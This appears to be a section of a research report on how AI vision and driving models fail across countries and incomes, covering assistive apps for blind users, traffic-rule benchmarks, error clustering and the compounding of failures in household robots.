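### Pears, peaches and medicine

*Misfitting With AI* mostly describes older software. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people living in the United States in March 2025. More than half said they check a product description with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. More than 45% said they would mostly rely on AI to read a medicine label.

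The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of products. The best model identified 98% of the products in clear photographs, but only 75% when the picture was blurred, rotated or badly framed. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69% when a picture had several of these problems.

This drop has nothing to do with geography. It affects people holding ordinary American groceries such as Campbell's soup and Kellogg's cereal, and it is as large as many of the gaps between rich and poor homes in object recognition tests. A blind person in a poor home abroad might take a blurred photograph of an object that is also rare in the training data. The headline figures don't separate products by country, so they don't measure how much worse the two problems are together.

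Survey respondents described harm and near misses. An app got the variety of a lotion wrong, and the lotion left a white cast on the user's skin. Another person became suspicious when a prescription seemed to last too long, and phoned the pharmacy. One app identified canned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. None of these errors can be traced to skewed training data. Users have reported different harms from cultural gaps, including an insulting description, wasted time, and text or products they couldn't identify. Such gaps plausibly cause injuries too, but this is an inference.

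### Users outside the United States

Both of these studies recruited only Americans. *Accessibility evaluation of major assistive mobile applications available for the visually impaired* (2024), which gives disability figures for India, reports that a large proportion of visually impaired people don't find assistive apps suitable for their needs, and cites low download numbers as a sign of this. One practical step would be to test apps on the banknotes of every country where they are on sale, since even the leading models confused notes from Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt. There are few designs to cover, and a wrong answer can cost the user money.

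*Touvigation* (2026) interviewed eight blind or low-vision people in Mandarin about using AI tools in unfamiliar indoor spaces. It recruited them through RedNote, a Chinese social network, so they probably lived in China. All were aged 19 to 31 and already used such tools every day, so they are a poor guide to older or less experienced users. These studies do not show how often the apps fail blind people in India, Africa or Latin America.

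### Recognizing the road and applying the wrong rule

An app that describes pictures leaves the decision to its user, while a driving system has to act on the picture itself. The driving system's choices are easier to grade than most because governments put traffic rules in writing.

Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, built a test from 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They made it in four steps:

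1. The team listed 13 kinds of situation in which national rules differ, such as turning at a red light, and wrote down each country's rule.
2. Software searched six public driving datasets for matching scenes.
3. A large Qwen model wrote the questions, with wrong options that would be right in another country.
4. The team swapped in other countries' rules and removed questions that turned out not to depend on them.

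The questions are described as human-verified, but experts reviewed only a random tenth of the candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on 91% of that sample and then checked the rest, so some answers are probably wrong.

The questions never name the country. They cover perception (what a sign or marking means), predicting what others will do, and planning the car's next move. In the "region" questions, the model must identify the country from clues such as license plates and then answer a question about that country's rules.

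Seven open models scored between 42.2% and 61.0% overall. The table shows the percentage scores of the best one, InternVL3-8B, with and without the relevant rule in the prompt.

| Country | Perception | With rule | Planning | With rule | Region | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93.4 | 94.9 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 39.0 | 63.3 |
| India | 87.3 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 68.6 |
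| United Kingdom | 84.2 | 84.6 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Singapore | 80.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| China | 75.3 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 83.5 | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Japan | 17.6 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 27.1 | 50.5 |

The Japanese perception score stands out. Japan's stop sign is a downward-pointing triangle, which means "give way" in many other countries. Ma and colleagues conclude that models often notice the sign but don't connect it with the Japanese rule. Another model, LLaVA-1.6, got 2.0% of these questions right. Guessing would do far better, so the model must have repeatedly chosen the same kind of wrong answer, as it would if it always gave the sign its foreign meaning.

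The team also sorted by hand about 500 errors made by InternVL3-8B and a version they had trained further. For InternVL3-8B, a missing local rule accounted for 84% of the sampled errors in Japan and 77% in India. In one example, the model correctly identified four countries from clues such as auto-rickshaws and Japanese writing. It then described the school warning sign in each as a yellow diamond, which was wrong for India, China and the United Kingdom.

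### How much the rule explains

A high score with the rule in the prompt doesn't prove that a model read the sign correctly and had lacked only the rule. In one of the benchmark's checks, Ma and colleagues removed the picture but left the rule in the prompt. InternVL3-8B still answered 65.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.0% when it had the picture but no rule. The two other models in this check showed the same pattern, so the rule must reveal some of the answers.

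Cautious answers help too. A model that always recommends slowing down or yielding will often be right, whatever the picture shows.

The results also don't follow wealth. Japan's results were poor even though it is a rich country with many pictures online, and InternVL3-8B did better on Indian perception questions than on those from Singapore, China or Britain. Performance seems to depend on whether a country's signs differ from the common pattern. Since the Japanese questions are mostly about road signs, one unusual sign may account for much of the Japanese result.

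The training experiment supports this reading. Ma and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, the local rule with the country's name removed. They gave a second copy, the student, only the scene and the question, and trained it to answer like the teacher. After training, InternVL3-8B's overall score rose from 61.0% to 77.3%, and the standard deviation between countries fell from 10.9 points to 4.9.

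For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same training raised perception accuracy in Japan from 16.4% to 97.2%, but accuracy on the region questions about Japan rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%. The model apparently learned what a few signs mean without learning much else about Japanese traffic rules. InternVL3-8B gained more on those questions (from 27.1% to 48.6%), so the method can sometimes teach more than signs. All the training material came from the six countries in the test, so the results don't show how either model would do in other countries.

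A car can identify its country by satellite navigation, and its maker can load the local rules. The benchmark withholds the country to test whether a model can infer it, which makes the test harder than real driving in this respect. But the models also did noticeably worse when the prompt contained the wrong rule, because they followed it without checking it against the scene. A car that crosses a border with outdated rules could have the same problem.

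The tests cover open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models. They didn't involve vehicles, so they document wrong answers rather than accidents.

### A model trained on Chinese roads

*ScenePilot-Bench* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how driving models trained in one country perform in another, which a benchmark of rules can't show. It used 3,847 hours of dashboard video from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 200,000 questions and answers about Chinese roads, then tested it on 100,000 questions from each of four other regions. They also trained a second model on data from countries that drive on the right and tested it on data from countries that drive on the left.

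The table compares them with the same Qwen model trained and tested on a mix of countries. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scene description | Spatial perception | Choice of maneuver | Planning overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | 93.7 | 74.5 | 29.5 | 51.2 |
| China | Europe | 92.6 | 73.9 | 12.7 | 57.6 |
| China | Japan and South Korea | 92.5 | 73.7 | 12.8 | 57.4 |
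| China | United States | 92.7 | 74.6 | 11.7 | 59.7 |
| China | Other countries | 92.0 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 63.4 |
| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 93.7 | 75.1 | 11.0 | 58.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scene understanding transfers well and that planning is the most sensitive to a change of country. The conclusion about planning holds for the choice of maneuver, where the scores abroad were less than half the score of the model trained on mixed countries. But the overall planning score was higher abroad, because the predicted paths were closer to the ones the cars actually took. Risk judgment fell in between, with scores of 70 to 75 abroad compared with 79 for the mixed model.

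The comparison has a serious gap because the paper gives no score for the Chinese model on Chinese roads. If the model also scored 12 there, its low scores abroad would have nothing to do with the change of country. The mixed model was evaluated on a different test, so its score is only a rough substitute for the missing one.

The maneuver score is also hard to interpret. Software estimated each car's path from the video and used it to label the car's speed (speeding up, braking or holding speed) and direction (turning left, turning right or going straight). A change in speed of just 0.15 meters per second each second counts as speeding up or braking. If an answer must get both speed and direction right, there are nine combinations, and random guessing would score about 11. The models abroad would then be doing little better than chance, but even GPT-5, without special training, scored only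 22.

The labels also record what the driver did, which may be only one of several legal choices. If the driver brakes to look for a parking space, a model that chooses to continue at the same speed gets no credit, even though that is also legal. Low scores therefore don't mean that the model would break foreign traffic rules.

The steady scores for scene description call for similar caution. The reference descriptions, written by another Qwen model, follow a fixed pattern of weather, time of day, type of road, number of lanes and level of risk. GPT-4o scored 92.9 without any training on the videos. A model could accurately describe every road in the test this way without being able to read any local signs.

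*GEODRIVE-BENCH* is therefore the better evidence that a model can recognize a scene and still choose the wrong action. *ScenePilot-Bench* is consistent with that result but can't establish it alone.

### Choosing from a list

Many decisions in an automated system are small, such as sorting a photograph into a category or choosing which department should receive a complaint. Some developers now use decision models for these tasks. The models are fast and cheap to run because they output a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text.

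Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested whether such models' errors cluster in particular places. One of their datasets has 17,798 everyday photographs with known locations, each showing one of 100 things. Four open decision models labeled 62.8% to 64.4% of these photographs correctly, compared with 50.1% for an older classifier trained specifically on that dataset.

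A model that makes more errors can appear to have more clusters, so the team corrected for this. They calculated a clustering score from the map of right and wrong answers, shuffled those answers at random among the same locations, and recalculated the score. If the errors are spread at random, the difference between the two scores should be about zero, however many errors there are.

The corrected scores were 19.5 to 28.2 for the decision models and 5.9 for the older classifier, so the more accurate models' errors were three to five times as clustered by this measure. The researchers suggest that regional imbalances in web training data may be the reason.

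The score measures how unlikely the pattern would be by chance, not how much lower accuracy is in the affected places or whether those places are poor. Most of the photographs come from the United States, so some clusters may separate one American region from another. The result also reversed on one of two collections of plant and animal photographs, where the decision models' errors were less clustered than the classifier's.

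Giving the models coordinates along with the picture hardly changed their accuracy on everyday photographs. An agent can easily attach a location to each image, but this finding suggests that coordinates alone won't help it recognize local objects.

### Robots in the home

General-purpose models can now also control robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models matched or beat specially trained ones on many robot benchmarks. A household robot controlled this way depends on the same kind of model that people use to describe photographs.

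Given the income gap in object recognition, such robots may fail more often in poor homes. But the tests that found this gap used single photographs, whereas a robot can look from another side when a handle is out of sight or a shelf is dark. That should reduce errors caused by bad light and blocked views, but it won't help if the model classifies a cooking fire as rubble from every angle.

Errors also matter more in a robot than in an app, because a person can ignore a wrong caption but can't recover a meal that a robot has thrown away. Reports of a household robot's success rate should therefore state the countries and incomes of the homes where its makers trained and tested it. Researchers could measure an income gap directly by giving the same robot the same tasks in richer and poorer homes in each country and recording the step at which any attempt failed.

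### Ten steps in a row

The number of steps matters because most household jobs need several things to go right. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps:

- at 95% per step, 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so about 60% of jobs succeed
- at 90% per step, 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35, so about 35% succeed

A five-point gap in object recognition could become a 25-point gap in completed jobs. But the steps in a real job aren't independent, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller.

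One reason is that the steps of a job take place in the same home. Suppose a robot succeeds at every step in half of all homes and at 90% of steps in the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes every job in the first group and 35% of jobs in the second. The average is 67% of jobs, higher than the 60% that the simple calculation predicts. A company that published only the 67% would hide the fact that all the failures occur in the second group.

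Steps also depend on one another. If the user asks for the red cup and the robot picks up an orange one, the job fails even if the other nine of its ten steps, including carrying and placing the cup, go perfectly.

A robot can also detect a failure and try again. In an example from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a gripping program reports success, but the camera on the robot's wrist shows the cup still on the shelf, so the robot looks from another side and tries a different grip.

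Suppose the robot detects a share *c* of its failures, never raises a false alarm, and can retry a step once with the same chance of success *p*. Each step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. The table shows the share of ten-step jobs that succeed.

| Success per attempt | No checking | Detects 20% of failures | Detects 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 66% | 89% |
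| 90% | 35% | 43% | 75% |

Good checking improves results more here than raising the success rate of each attempt from 90% to 95%. But a model is likely to be worst at detecting errors that come from its own training. With a camera, it can tell whether the robot is holding something, but not that the object is a water cooler if it has learned to call such pots flowerpots. A second attempt will probably end the same way. For unfamiliar objects, the 20% column may therefore be more accurate, even if the robot catches most of its slips.

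A person who lives in the home doesn't share the model's gaps, so asking them is often the better check. But asking takes the user's time, and a robot that asks at every step is hardly worth having. Asking makes sense before steps that can't be undone, such as throwing something away, and when the model gives similar probabilities to two answers. The second rule fails when the model is confident and wrong, as seems to happen with the Japanese stop sign.

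Asking the user also works less well for some people than for others, and those who depend most on an assistant may be the least able to correct it. A sighted person can glance at the cup, but a blind person may need to touch it and can't confirm its color without another source.

### What developers publish

Some developers report results by region or income in their papers. Meta's paper on DINOv3 gives accuracy for low- and high-income homes, and Google's paper on SigLIP 2 reports results on Dollar Street and GeoDE. These results are useful, but they cover only the image encoder, not the language model, the user's questions or any attempt to check the answer.

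Outside researchers can fill only part of the gap. Ma and colleagues left commercial models out of their driving test because they couldn't examine the training data or adapt the models. Researchers can still send pictures to a commercial assistant and grade its replies, as Garg and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but they can't see how often people in each country use the product, what they photograph, or how often they correct it or give up. A developer that keeps such records could publish failure rates by country without releasing anyone's pictures. Breaking those rates down by income would be harder, because an app has no good reason to ask for it. A developer would need volunteers to report their income, as the families in Dollar Street did.
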